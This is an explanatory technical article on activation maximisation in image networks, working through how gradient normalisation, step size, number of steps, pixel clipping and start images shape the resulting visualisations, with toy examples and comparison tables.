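# Gradient normalisation, step size and pixel clipping in activation maximisation

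## What is activation maximisation, and where do these settings enter?

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, is a way of finding out what one part of an image network responds to. A program starts with an image, often random noise, and changes its pixel values little by little so that the chosen part responds more strongly. After a set number of rounds the program stops, and a person tries to infer from the resulting picture what that part detects. A famous offshoot is DeepDream, which three people at Google used in 2015 to turn photographs of clouds into animals.

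An image network can be treated as a very long formula whose inputs are the pixel values of a picture, three per pixel for a colour image (red, green and blue). The formula works in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the post that introduced DeepDream, gives 10 to 30 layers as typical. In a network that classifies photographs, the last layer has one number for each class, such as "banana" or "dumbbell".

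Training adjusts the weights, which are the constants in the formula, over millions of example pictures until the last layer gives the right classes. It doesn't record what any number in the layers before the last stands for. Broadly, early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. This rule of thumb describes layers as a whole, so it doesn't show what any particular number is for.

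A unit is the part of the network under study, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the usual choices of unit in *Feature Visualization*. A unit can be a single neuron, which gives one number for one position in the image. It can be a channel, where the network applies the same small filter at every position to produce a grid of numbers, and the activation is usually their mean. Or it can be one of the class outputs at the end of the network. For class outputs, Olah et al. preferred the raw score (the logit) to the probability that the network computes from all the scores together, because the easiest way to raise the probability of "banana" is often to lower the scores of other classes.

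### Why make a picture at all?

The idea is older than neural networks of this kind. In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. The counterpart for an artificial network is to run many photographs through it and look at the few that activate a unit most.

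*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists several problems with this. The collection may not contain the image that would activate the unit best. Even when it does, a photograph has many things in it. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that picture alone whether the bird or the branch was responsible. An image that a program builds up from noise has few or no irrelevant objects, because a branch will appear only if drawing it raises the activation. Olah and colleagues describe the advantage as separating what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to be in the same photograph.

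For example, Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesised images for the class "dumbbell" in one of their networks, and the dumbbells came out with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the training pictures had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. A high score on ordinary photographs of dumbbells would not have revealed this.

The synthetic image depends on the settings of the program that generates it as well as on the unit. This weakens the argument, which assumes that whatever appears in the image is there because of the unit.

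### The objective and where it came from

Activation maximisation means finding the image x that maximises a unit's activation f(x) while the network's weights stay fixed. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) posed the problem and named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. DeepDream later applied the same idea to all the units of a layer at once.

Without a limit on the pixel values, this problem may have no solution. If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values, doubling every value doubles the activation, so the activation can grow without limit. Erhan and colleagues avoided this by searching only among images of a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). They started from random values between 0 and 1, moved the image in the direction that raised the activation, and after every step rescaled the whole image to the average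 norm of the images in their dataset. For handwritten digits, they also tried keeping each pixel value between 0 and 1, which is much closer to what DeepDream programs do, but they reported that this gave worse results.

Their images were tiny, with digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12. On these, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit, which surprised them. With photograph patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the starts no longer agreed. So even for images this small, we can't assume that each unit has one best picture that any sensible procedure will find.

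Google published the DeepDream code in July 2015 with a short post, *DeepDream* (2015). The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, lists three tricks for getting good images: shift the image by a random amount before each step, work at several image sizes in turn, and normalise the step size. The code also clips pixel values by default.

Nguyen and colleagues write the basic update as the old image plus a step size times the gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) give the same formula in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, and apply the method to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, as well as to older types. This standard formula includes neither normalisation (rescaling the gradient) nor clipping (cutting off pixel values), though a program might also do either.

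### One pass through the loop

Activation maximisation uses the input gradient. Each entry in this gradient is the change in activation caused by a tiny change in one pixel value, divided by that tiny change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, and backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training networks, computes all of them in a single backward pass. Training uses gradients to change the weights, whereas activation maximisation uses them to change the image while the weights stay fixed.

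TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial with complete code, has a loop short enough to follow line by line. It uses a network called InceptionV3, and in its simplest version it goes like this:

1. Load a start image x and convert its pixel values to the scale that the network expects. The tutorial starts from a photograph of a Labrador. For the study of a single unit, random noise is a common choice.
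2. Run x through the network and read off the activation f(x). This is the forward pass.
3. Run the computation backwards to get the input gradient g.
4. Divide the whole of g by one number, the standard deviation of its entries. The code adds a hundred-millionth to that number so that it never divides by zero.
5. Multiply the result by the step size, 0.01, and add it to x.
6. Set every pixel value below -1 to -1, and every value above 1 to 1.
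7. Go back to the forward pass. After 100 rounds, convert the pixel values to the 0 to 255 of an ordinary image file and show the picture.

The middle of this list fits on one line:

x becomes clip(x + step size × g / std(g))

The tutorial maximises the sum of the mean activations of two layers. The same loop can be used to study a single unit if that unit's activation replaces f.

The unit affects this formula only through g, and the programmer chooses everything else. The division changes how far the image moves in one round but not the direction, and the clip keeps each pixel value within the range possible in a real photograph. The 2015 notebook and Keras' *Deep Dream* both divide by the mean absolute value of the gradient instead of the standard deviation, and the notebook's default step size is 1.5, 150 times the tutorial's.

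### Why the valid range differs between networks

Whether that last number is large depends on the scale the pixels are on. An ordinary image file stores each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as possible). A preprocessing step usually converts these numbers before the network receives them. The people who trained the network chose the conversion, and the weights fit only inputs on the resulting scale. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that there is no standard conversion and that the wrong one can give incorrect outputs.

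TensorFlow's *imagenet_utils.preprocess_input* offers three conventions for preparing pixel values. The first maps the range 0 to 255 onto -1 to 1, and InceptionV3 uses it. The second divides by 255, then subtracts each colour's average over a large set of photographs and divides by its standard deviation. PyTorch's *resnet50* lists these constants for ResNet-50, a widely used network. The third subtracts the average colour without scaling and orders the colour channels blue, green, red. The 2015 notebook uses this convention with its network, GoogLeNet.

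The valid range runs from the converted value of black to the converted value of full colour. The ranges for the last two networks in this table were calculated from the published constants.

| Network | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 (TensorFlow) | -1 to 1 | -1 to 1 | -1 to 1 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | -2.12 to 2.25 | -2.04 to 2.43 | -1.80 to 2.64 |
| GoogLeNet (*Deep Dreams*) | -122 to 133 | -116 to 139 | -104 to 151 |

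A step size of 1.5 is about 0.6% of a range 255 wide, and a step size of 0.01 is 0.5% of a range 2 wide. Relative to the range, the two recipes use similar step sizes, but this comparison is rough because they normalise the gradient by different numbers.

The table also shows how easily a clip range copied from one model to another can produce an image that reveals little about the unit. If someone runs the tutorial's loop on ResNet-50 but forgets to change the clip limits from -1 and 1, the calculated range for red is only about 65 to 182 out of 255, so the image will look washed out whatever the unit responds to. With GoogLeNet, the same mistake would let each colour move only one brightness level either side of the average, producing a flat, greyish rectangle.

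### A unit small enough to work by hand

Real networks have too many pixels and too many layers for anyone to trace what a setting does to the picture. A made-up unit is more convenient. Imagine a grey image with just four pixels, whose values are a, b, c and d, and a unit with the activation

f = 3a + b - 0.1c + 0.1d

The valid pixel range is -1 (black) to 1 (white), as for InceptionV3. The start image has all four pixels at zero, so it is mid-grey. The formula shows that the unit responds mainly to a bright first pixel and a third as strongly to a bright second one. A darker third pixel or a brighter fourth one also raises the activation, but each has only a thirtieth of the first pixel's weight, so they matter little when describing what the unit responds to.

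This unit is simpler than nearly anything in a real network. Its gradient is the same for every image, whereas in a real network the gradient shifts as the image changes, and early changes can affect those made in later rounds. The simplicity is useful because the unit stays the same from run to run, so if two runs from the same start produce different images, the difference must come from the settings.

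For a real network, we have no such formula to check the picture against. Nguyen and colleagues ran the plain method on the "bell pepper" output of a standard classifier and got an image that the network classified as a bell pepper but that looks like coloured static to a person. Olah and colleagues found that carefully tuning the step size did not get rid of this kind of noise. People are more likely to trust a picture with clean shapes and strong contrast than one that looks like static, but the clean picture also came from a loop with settings, so we still need to ask which of its properties come from the unit and which come from the loop.

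## What does dividing the gradient by its standard deviation change?

Dividing the input gradient by its standard deviation makes every step roughly the same length, whatever the gradient's size, and leaves the direction unchanged. People do it mainly to avoid finding a new step size for every unit. Alexander Mordvintsev, one of the three people behind DeepDream, wrote in a 2016 TensorFlow notebook, in a comment next to the division, that the same step size should then work for different layers and networks. izgzhen (2018) posted a copy of the notebook, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, and bapoczos, in *deep-dream-tensorflow*, credits the work to Mordvintsev. Chollet (2016), in *How convolutional neural networks see the world*, gave the slightly different reason that normalising avoids very small and very large gradients, which makes the ascent smooth.

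Raw gradients vary a lot, partly for reasons unrelated to what a unit detects. For example, if a channel has a 14 by 14 grid of responses, summing them instead of averaging them makes the gradient 196 times as large.

The pixel scale matters even more. If we convert an image from the range -1 to 1 to the range 0 to 255, each pixel value has to change 127.5 times as much, and each unit of change affects the activation 127.5 times less. Without normalisation, the step size must therefore be about 16,000 times as large. Normalisation reduces that factor to 127.5, so Mordvintsev's "different networks" still have to share a pixel scale to use the same step size. His default was 1.0 on pixels from 0 to 255. On InceptionV3, where pixels range from -1 to 1, a step of 1.0 would be half the valid range.

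### The direction stays the same and the length is nearly fixed

The four-pixel unit has the activation f = 3a + b - 0.1c + 0.1d, so its gradient is (3, 1, -0.1, 0.1), with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.227. Dividing the gradient by its standard deviation and multiplying by a step size of 0.1 moves the pixels by 0.245, 0.082, -0.008 and 0.008. The first pixel still moves three times as far as the second and thirty times as far as either of the others, as it would without the division.

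To measure the length of the whole step, we can use the RMS (root mean square), which is the square root of the average squared value. For any list of numbers, the squared RMS equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. It follows that

RMS of the step = step size × sqrt(1 + (mean/std)²)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the gradient. If the positive and negative entries roughly cancel, the mean is close to zero and the step is about as long as the step size. For the four-pixel unit they don't cancel, and the step comes out at 0.129 instead of 0.1.

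The extra factor can become very large when the gradient's entries are nearly equal, because the standard deviation measures only how much they differ from each other. For example, a unit that responds to overall brightness might have the activation a + b + c + d. All four entries of its gradient are 1, so the standard deviation is zero and the divisor is just the hundred-millionth that TensorFlow's code adds. With the tutorial's step size of 0.01, every pixel would increase by a million, and the clip would turn the image white in a single step. Dividing by the RMS would increase each pixel by 0.01. A real gradient with 150,528 entries is very unlikely to be this uniform, but a mean ten times the standard deviation would still make the step ten times too long.

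Subtracting the mean first, as statisticians do when they standardise data, would be a mistake here because it changes the gradient's direction. The four-pixel gradient would become (2, 0, -1.1, -0.9) before the division. The second pixel, which has the second-largest effect on the unit's activation, would not change, and the fourth would get darker although brightening it increases the activation.

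### Which number do published programs divide by?

At least four divisors are in use. TensorFlow's tutorial uses the standard deviation, and Keras' *Deep Dream* uses the mean absolute value. Mordvintsev's notebook uses both, the standard deviation for visualising single channels and the mean absolute value for DeepDream. Chollet used the RMS. The fourth divisor is the L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squares, which is the usual choice in optimisation theory. *Visualizing what convnets learn* (fchollet, 2020), the Keras example that replaced the 2016 post, also uses it.

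Function names in the code don't always match what they compute. In izgzhen's copy, normalize_std, which the notebook uses to rescale by frequency band, calculates the RMS, not the standard deviation.

This table gives the calculated effect of each divisor on the four-pixel unit, with a step size of 0.1 throughout.

| Divisor | Value | First pixel moves | Second pixel moves | RMS of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
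| Standard deviation | 1.227 | 0.245 | 0.082 | 0.129 |
| RMS | 1.583 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.100 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.050 | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.151 |
| L2 length | 3.165 | 0.095 | 0.032 | 0.050 |

So a step size of 0.1 moves the first pixel three times as far in one program as in another. For this unit, switching the divisor has the same effect as changing the step size, because the gradient never changes. In a real network, the ratio between two divisors can change during a run, and then no single rescaling of the step size makes the two programs equivalent.

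We can still convert roughly between the two step sizes if we assume that the gradient's entries follow a bell curve around zero. Their mean absolute value is then about 0.8 times their standard deviation. The 2015 notebook divides by the mean absolute value, so its step size of 1.5 moves a typical pixel value by about 1.9, or 0.7% of its range. TensorFlow's 0.01 moves it by 0.5%. The two recipes therefore differ a little more than if we had only compared their step sizes as fractions of the pixel range.

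The L2 length is different from the other three because it is a sum over pixels and not an average. It equals the RMS times the square root of the number of pixel values, so an L2-normalised step has an RMS of

step size / sqrt(number of pixel values)

fchollet's images are 180 by 180 pixels in three colours, which makes 97,200 values, and the square root of that is 312. The step size is 10, which looks enormous on a scale from -1 to 1, but the typical pixel value moves by only 0.032. If we doubled the width and height, there would be four times as many values to share the same total length, and each would move by 0.016. Anyone who enlarges the image has to raise the step size to get the same effect per pixel.

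Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, divided the gradient by its L2 length for networks that control simulated robot arms. The camera images are 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, with values from 0 to 1, and the step size was 0.1. By the same calculation, a typical pixel value moves by 0.0009 per step, less than a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. Twenty steps in the same direction would move it by only 0.018. The researchers also blurred, resized and shifted the image before each step. If these settings are as reported, the blur changed the starting noise far more than the gradient did.

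This assumes that the gradient covers the whole image, as it does for the average of a channel. A single neuron responds only to a patch. If the patch stays the same size while the image around it grows, the extra gradient entries are all zero, which lowers the averages but doesn't change the L2 length. Suppose 1% of the entries are equal in size, half positive and half negative, and the rest are zero. Dividing by the standard deviation or the RMS then moves the pixel values in the patch by ten times the step size, and dividing by the mean absolute value moves them by a hundred times the step size. A step size that works for a channel can therefore be far too big for one neuron in that channel.

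### Rescaling the activation doesn't change the images

If we multiply a unit's activation by 1,000, every entry of the gradient and its standard deviation become 1,000 times as large, so the factor cancels when we divide. Khaled, Mishchenko and Jin (2023) describe this property in *DoWG Unleashed* for normalised gradient descent, the same procedure used to minimise a function. Multiplying the function by a positive constant doesn't change the trajectory.

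The same goes for any function h whose slope is positive everywhere. By the chain rule, the gradient of h(f) is the gradient of f times the slope of h at the current activation. This slope is a single number for the whole image, so the division removes it, even if it changes from step to step.

For example, when a class output has a probability of 0.001, the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by 0.001, so it is 1,000 times as large. Plain gradient ascent would therefore take steps 1,000 times as large on the log-probability. After normalisation, maximising either one produces the same sequence of images, apart from the effect of any small constant in the divisor. Chollet maximised the probability of "sea snake" in a network called VGG16 and quickly reached 99.9%, but the image looked nothing like a sea snake, and switching to the log-probability wouldn't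 have helped.

This doesn't make the choice between a class's probability and its logit irrelevant. Because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores, the two gradients point in different directions. (In a network that calculates each class's probability from that class's score alone, they would point in the same direction.)

The rule also applies only to the objective as a whole. TensorFlow's tutorial adds the mean activations of two layers, and doubling one of them would change the balance and therefore the picture. Doubling the activation would also change the picture in a program that subtracts a penalty for noisy images. Keras squares the responses before averaging them, which gives extra weight to positions that already respond strongly. This changes the path even though squaring is an increasing function for positive numbers.

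### A weak unit gets the same steps as a strong one

Because the factor cancels, you can't tell its size from the image. Suppose a second unit's activation is a thousandth of the four-pixel unit's. With the standard deviation as the divisor and a step size of 0.1, one step raises the first unit's activation by 0.817 and the second's by 0.000817. The two images are identical at every step, so someone who saw only the images would conclude that both units are equally sensitive to the pattern.

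In a large network, dividing the gradient by its standard deviation means that a unit that hardly responds to anything in the image can still change the picture as much as the most responsive unit. Without normalisation, and with the same step size for both, the weak unit's image would stay close to the starting noise. This would be a crude and unreliable warning that the unit responds weakly, because the size of the gradient also depends on choices such as whether activations are summed or averaged.

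The activation itself provides the missing information. izgzhen's copy of the notebook prints the score at each step of its simplest version, and TensorFlow prints the loss below the image. People tend to leave these numbers out when they put the finished picture in a paper or a gallery. Showing the activation at the start and end of the run beside the picture would at least tell readers whether 100 steps had changed the unit's response by 50 or by 0.05.

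Ignoring the size of the gradient is an advantage for optimisation. *Beyond Convexity* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) considers functions with plateaus, where the gradient is tiny, and cliffs, where it is huge. Plain gradient descent gets stuck on the plateaus if the step size is small and bounces between the cliffs if it is large. Normalised steps cross both at the same pace. Hazan and colleagues proved that following the gradient's direction alone gets close to the best value, provided the direction of steepest descent never leads away from the best point until the search is nearly there. An image network isn't guaranteed to meet this condition.

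Normalisation therefore makes it easier to produce a picture for any unit, including units where a faint picture or none would have been more informative.

### Why doesn't the image settle down?

Plain gradient ascent slows down as it approaches a smooth maximum, because the gradient shrinks to zero there. Normalised steps stay as long as ever. Take a unit that depends on one pixel w and has the activation -w²/2, which is highest at w = 0. The gradient is -w, and dividing it by its own size leaves only +1 or -1. With a step size of 0.1, a pixel at 0.05 moves to -0.05, then back to 0.05, and so on for ever. (A single number has a standard deviation of zero, so this example needs one of the other divisors.)

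In *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations*, Li and Tan (2026) proved that this cycle can occur at any constant step size in Muon, a recent method for training language models that also divides by the size of the gradient. They used the same function with the sign reversed, because training minimises a function instead of maximising it.

This jitter doesn't depend on the shape of the function. If every step has a length of at least s, two successive images are at least s apart, so they can't both be closer than s/2 to the maximum. The image can pass near the maximum, but it can't stay there unless the step size decreases.

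In the theory of normalised gradient descent, Hazan and colleagues tie the step size to the accuracy they want, and their algorithm returns the best point of the run instead of the last one. Khaled and colleagues also give a guarantee only for the best point, and they show a run in which the function value starts to oscillate in the later steps. DeepDream programs normally return the last image.

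*Last-Iterate Convergence Rate of Normalized Gradient Descent under Hölder Smoothness* (Takezawa and Gorbunov, 2026) gives a bound on the error of the last point. For smooth convex (bowl-shaped) functions, this bound after T steps is (1 + ln T)² times the known bound for the best point, or about 31 times after 100 steps. These are worst-case bounds, and no one has proved that the gap is real for smooth functions, although the paper's numerical search for bad cases suggests that it is. Plain gradient descent with a suitable constant step size has no such gap, so normalisation makes things worse here.

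The remedy is to shrink the steps. Takezawa and Gorbunov showed that decreasing the step size linearly towards zero removes the extra factor. For smooth functions, whether or not they have a single best point, *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that the average size of the gradient over the run goes to zero if the steps shrink in proportion to 1/sqrt(t + 1), where t is the number of steps taken. A simpler option for activation maximisation is to record the activation at every step and keep the image with the highest one.

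With the default settings, the jitter may not matter much. TensorFlow's step size of 0.01 corresponds to little more than one brightness level out of 255, which is hard to see, although 0.1 would be about 13 levels. Many runs also stop before reaching a maximum. In the log from Keras's example, the objective rose at every step at the first image size, from 0.45 to 5.69, and was still rising when the program moved on to the next size.

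Fixed-length steps also can't diverge the way plain gradient steps can. For the function 100x²/2, plain gradient descent diverges when the step size exceeds 0.02, and at 0.03 every step doubles the distance from the minimum. With normalised steps, a poorly chosen step size causes slow progress or coarse jitter, but the error doesn't grow without bound.

### What happens when the gradient is zero?

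Normalisation doesn't help when the gradient is zero, because a zero gradient has no direction. The usual cause is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If a unit's value is negative before the ReLU, its output is zero and stays zero after a tiny change to any pixel, so the gradient is zero.

Suppose the four-pixel unit subtracts a threshold of 0.5 from f and then applies a ReLU. On the grey start image, the value before the ReLU is -0.5, so the output and all four entries of the gradient are zero. Each round therefore adds nothing to the image, and after 100 rounds the program outputs the same grey image. If we instead take the gradient of the value before the ReLU, it is still (3, 1, -0.1, 0.1). One usual step then raises this value by 0.817, from -0.5 to 0.317, and the unit becomes active.

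Mordvintsev did the same with GoogLeNet. He explains in a comment in izgzhen's copy that he takes the outputs before the ReLU so that channels with negative initial activations have non-zero gradients.

Reading a single neuron before the ReLU instead of after it makes no difference if the neuron is already active, because the ReLU has a slope of 1 there. It does make a difference for the average of a channel. Only active positions contribute to the average after the ReLU, so the gradient strengthens the pattern only where the starting noise happened to trigger it. The average before the ReLU also has a gradient at inactive positions, so optimisation pushes the pattern to appear there as well. Reading before the ReLU doesn't help if inactive ReLUs in earlier layers block every path from the pixels to the unit.

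The small constant in the divisor doesn't solve this problem either. Without it, a zero gradient would be divided by zero, which computers record as "not a number". Adding that to the image would turn every pixel into "not a number" too. With the constant, the program divides zero by 0.00000001 and gets zero, so the image is preserved but doesn't change.

The constant does matter when gradients are tiny but not zero, and the programs handle it differently. TensorFlow adds 0.00000001 (1e-8) to the divisor, and Chollet added 0.00001 (1e-5). Keras adds nothing, but replaces the divisor with 0.000001 (1e-6) whenever it would be smaller. The next table shows the calculated fraction of a full step that remains in each case.

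| Size of the gradient, by the program's own measure | 1e-8 added | 1e-5 added | Floor of 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | 99.99% | 91% | 100% |
| 1e-5 | 99.9% | 50% | 100% |
| 1e-6 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| 1e-8 | 50% | 0.1% | 1% |

A constant of 1e-8 noticeably shortens the steps only for extremely insensitive units, while 1e-5 shortens them at much larger gradients. Chollet's pixels were also on the 0 to 255 scale, where gradients are 127.5 times smaller, so his constant could have shortened the steps for weak units that TensorFlow's code would amplify in full. With his constant, probability and log-probability also stop being equivalent objectives when the probability is small. If the log-probability's gradient has an RMS of 0.01 and the probability is 0.0001, the probability's own gradient has an RMS of 1e-6. In Chollet's program, the log-probability would get 99.9% of a full step and the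 probability would get 9%.

A large enough constant stops the jitter. Close to a maximum, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so the program is effectively doing plain gradient ascent with the step size divided by the constant. Jawanpuria, Garai and Mishra (2026), in *Constant Step Sizes for Muon-Type Spectral Optimizers on Strongly Convex Quadratics*, tested this with Muon-type methods on bowl-shaped functions. At the same step size, the error levelled off between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its initial value without a constant, but kept falling towards zero with a constant of 3.08.

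TensorFlow's constant is far too small to stop the jitter. For a unit with the activation -Lw²/2, where L is the peak's curvature, the jitter dies out only if L is less than twice the constant divided by the step size. With a constant of 1e-8 and a step size of 0.01, L would have to be below 0.000002. The one-pixel unit above has an L of 1, so its pixel would keep switching between about 0.005 and -0.005.

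## How do step size and number of steps shape the image?

With normalised gradients, the step size and the number of steps together limit how far the image can move from its start. Every step has nearly the same length, so after 100 steps of 0.01 the image can be at most 1.0 away from where it began, measured as the RMS of the change over all pixel values. In general,

RMS distance from the start ≤ step size × number of steps

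The image reaches this limit only if every step points in the same direction. If each step were at right angles to all the earlier ones, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and 100 steps of 0.01 would move the image only 0.1 from its starting point. Steps can also cancel each other, which moves the image even less.

When the gradient is divided by its standard deviation, the formula assumes that the gradient's mean is close to zero. If it isn't, the limit is higher, as it is for the four-pixel unit. The limit applies to the RMS change over the whole image, so pixel values in a small patch can move much further.

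### How far do published recipes let the image move?

The simplest version of Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook, in izgzhen's copy, takes 20 steps of 1.0. TensorFlow's tutorial takes 100 steps of 0.01. The blog post *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* uses code mostly from a Google DeepDream notebook but takes 10 steps of 0.1. wootfish's script version of the 2015 DeepDream code takes 10 steps at each of four image sizes.

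The next table gives the limit for these programs, for fchollet's Keras example and for the robot-arm study by Dai and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the published settings, not measured.

| Recipe | Start image | Divisor | Step size × steps | Furthest move | Share of valid range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mordvintsev 2016 (izgzhen) | Near-grey noise | Standard deviation | 1.0 × 20 | 20 out of 255 | 8% |
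| TensorFlow | Photograph | Standard deviation | 0.01 × 100 | 1.0 out of 2 | 50% |
| *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* | Full-range noise | Standard deviation | 0.1 × 10 | 1.0 out of 2 | 50% (nominal) |
| fchollet | Near-grey noise | L2 length | 10 × 30 | 0.96 out of 2 | 48% |
| DeepDream 2015 (wootfish) | Photograph | Mean absolute value | 1.5 × 40 | 60 out of 255 | 24% |
| Dai and colleagues | Full-range noise | L2 length | 0.1 × 20 | 0.018 out of 1 | 1.8% |

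The 24% for the 2015 code is a limit on the average absolute change, because the code divides the gradient by its mean absolute value. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the limit on the RMS change is about 29%. Both figures assume that enlarging the image between sizes doesn't increase the changes already made.

The figure for Dai and colleagues assumes that their visualisations are the same size as the robots' camera images. If the visualisations were larger, the share would be even smaller.

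The blog post's 50% is nominal because the code scales the pixels from -1 to 1 for InceptionV3 but then feeds them to VGG19. In TensorFlow, VGG19 takes pixels on the 255-level scale with the average colour subtracted. On that scale, a move of 1.0 is only 0.4% of the range, and the network receives an image that is never more than one brightness level away from the average colour. The author still got patterns, and for one channel the picture showed "clearly the same feature" as the one in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images.

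Small changes to pixels can cause large changes in activation. In another experiment, Zhu and Cangelosi started from photographs and used 30 steps of gradient ascent to make a network assign them to a wrong class chosen in advance. With ResNet50V2, this worked even when each pixel could move from its original value by at most 1% of the pixel range. Mordvintsev's limit of 8% therefore still allows large changes in what a network computes.

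At the other extreme, the limit can be too loose to have any effect. The last version in TensorFlow's tutorial takes 100 steps of 0.01 at each of five image sizes. The calculated limit for those 500 steps is 250% of the valid range, so only clipping confines the image.

### Why do equal products give different images?

Taking 100 steps of 0.01 has the same limit as taking 10 steps of 0.1. The four-pixel unit's gradient never changes, so both would also give the same image for that unit, as long as no pixel leaves the valid range. For example, 40 steps of 0.01 and a single step of 0.4 both take the grey start image to 0.978, 0.326, -0.033 and 0.033.

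To see a difference, we need a unit whose gradient depends on the image. Take another made-up unit with the activation

f = a + 2ab

where a and b are two pixel values. The second pixel matters only when the first isn't grey, and the brighter the first one is, the more the second one adds. On a grey start image, where both are zero, the gradient is (1, 0). This table shows the calculated result of three runs that all have the same product of 1.0, with the L2 length as the divisor.

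| Steps | First pixel | Second pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 steps of 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.46 |
| 10 steps of 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 1.65 |

One large step adds a scaled-up copy of the first gradient to the start image. The second pixel doesn't change because it had no effect on the unit while the first pixel was grey. Someone who saw only this image would conclude that the unit responds to just one pixel. With ten steps, the program recalculates the gradient nine times, so the second pixel gets brighter once the first has begun to.

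The same thing happens on a larger scale in a real network. If ReLUs are its only non-linear parts, the activation is linear in the pixel values until some ReLU switches on or off. Up to that point, splitting a step into smaller ones makes no difference. After it, the gradient is different, but a long step continues in the old direction. In a network with millions of ReLU outputs, a very small change to the image will switch some of them.

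A step can also be so long that it lowers the activation, which is called overshooting. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to one particular light grey, and its activation for a pixel value w is

f = 1 - (w - 0.35)²

The mid-grey start, w = 0, has an activation of 0.88. The gradient is positive, so one step of 1.0 turns the pixel white and the activation drops to 0.58. Ten steps of 0.1 move the pixel to 0.4, after which it alternates between 0.3 and 0.4. The activation is 0.9975 at both values. The white pixel has far more contrast than the grey one, but it is the wrong answer because its activation is lower.

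For a peak with this shape, a step lowers the activation when

step size > 2 × size of the gradient / curvature

The curvature of this unit is 2, and the gradient at the start is 0.7, so any step longer than 0.7 overshoots. At w = 0.3 the gradient has shrunk to 0.1, so any step longer than 0.1 overshoots. A step size that is safe at the start of a run can therefore be too large near the end.

Some researchers start with large steps and shorten them later. *The Mind's Eye* (2021) lowers the learning rate (the step size) linearly over the run. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, uses learning rates of 11, 6 and 1 in successive phases, so that the early steps establish an object and the later ones refine it.

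Smaller steps take longer because more of them are needed, and each one requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. This is probably why the blog post uses only ten steps; its code ran in about a minute on a laptop without a graphics processor.

### How much of the start image remains?

Unless the program clips or blurs the image, the finished picture is the start image plus the sum of all the steps. Gradient ascent doesn't change parts of the start image that have no effect on the unit, and it changes parts with a weak effect slowly.

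Suppose we start the four-pixel unit from strong noise, with the values -0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and -0.5, and the step size times the number of steps is 0.4. The result is 0.778, 0.426, 0.567 and -0.467. The third pixel is brighter than the second, and the fourth is clearly dark. This is misleading, because the unit slightly prefers a dark third pixel and a bright fourth one. At a step size of 0.1, the third pixel would take 74 steps to fall to mid-grey, whereas the first would reach white in five.

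If the starting noise is a tenth as strong, the same run ends at 0.958, 0.336, 0.027 and -0.017. The last two pixels still have the wrong sign, but they are too close to grey for anyone to notice.

We can make the same comparison for the published recipes by dividing the limit on movement by the standard deviation of the starting noise. The ratio is about 70 for Mordvintsev's notebook, which starts from a flat grey of 100 plus noise less than one brightness level wide. It is about 13 for fchollet's example, where the noise lies within 0.125 of mid-grey. The noise should be hard to see in both finished images if the steps mostly point in the same direction.

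The blog post starts from noise that fills the whole nominal range, so the ratio is only 1.7. Even if all ten steps pointed the same way, much of the noise would remain. A speckled image from this program is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to speckles. In Dai and colleagues' program, the noise is 16 times as strong as the furthest move, so without the program's blurring the result would be almost entirely noise.

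A photograph is different, because its contents are meaningful to us. The standard deviation of colours in the photographs used to train these networks is about 23% of the range, according to PyTorch's constants for ResNet-50. TensorFlow's limit of 50% is about twice that, and the 2015 code's is about the same size. This is why a DeepDream picture still looks like the original photograph with other things added. That is fine for art, but it makes the picture awkward to use as evidence about a unit, because a shape that looks like a dog may come from the dog in the photograph.

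*Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses photographs to study what a unit responds to in a particular image. It reports that earlier attempts usually failed because unnatural patterns spread across the image when nothing kept it close to the photograph, or because the image hardly changed visibly when the program did keep it close. To address this, it proposes penalising changes to the network's responses in an intermediate layer.

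Even then, the image can mislead. Starting from a photograph of an iguana, the researchers maximised the class outputs that the photograph had inhibited most, including "school bus", and the image changed substantially. They point out that someone could wrongly infer that the network had seen something like a school bus in the iguana.

The start image can also matter when none of it remains visible, because it determines the first gradient the program follows. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images. They changed a compressed version of the image, in which most values lie between -3 and 3. Their 100 steps could move each value by about 5, or about 83% of that range, so the result could end up far from the start image.

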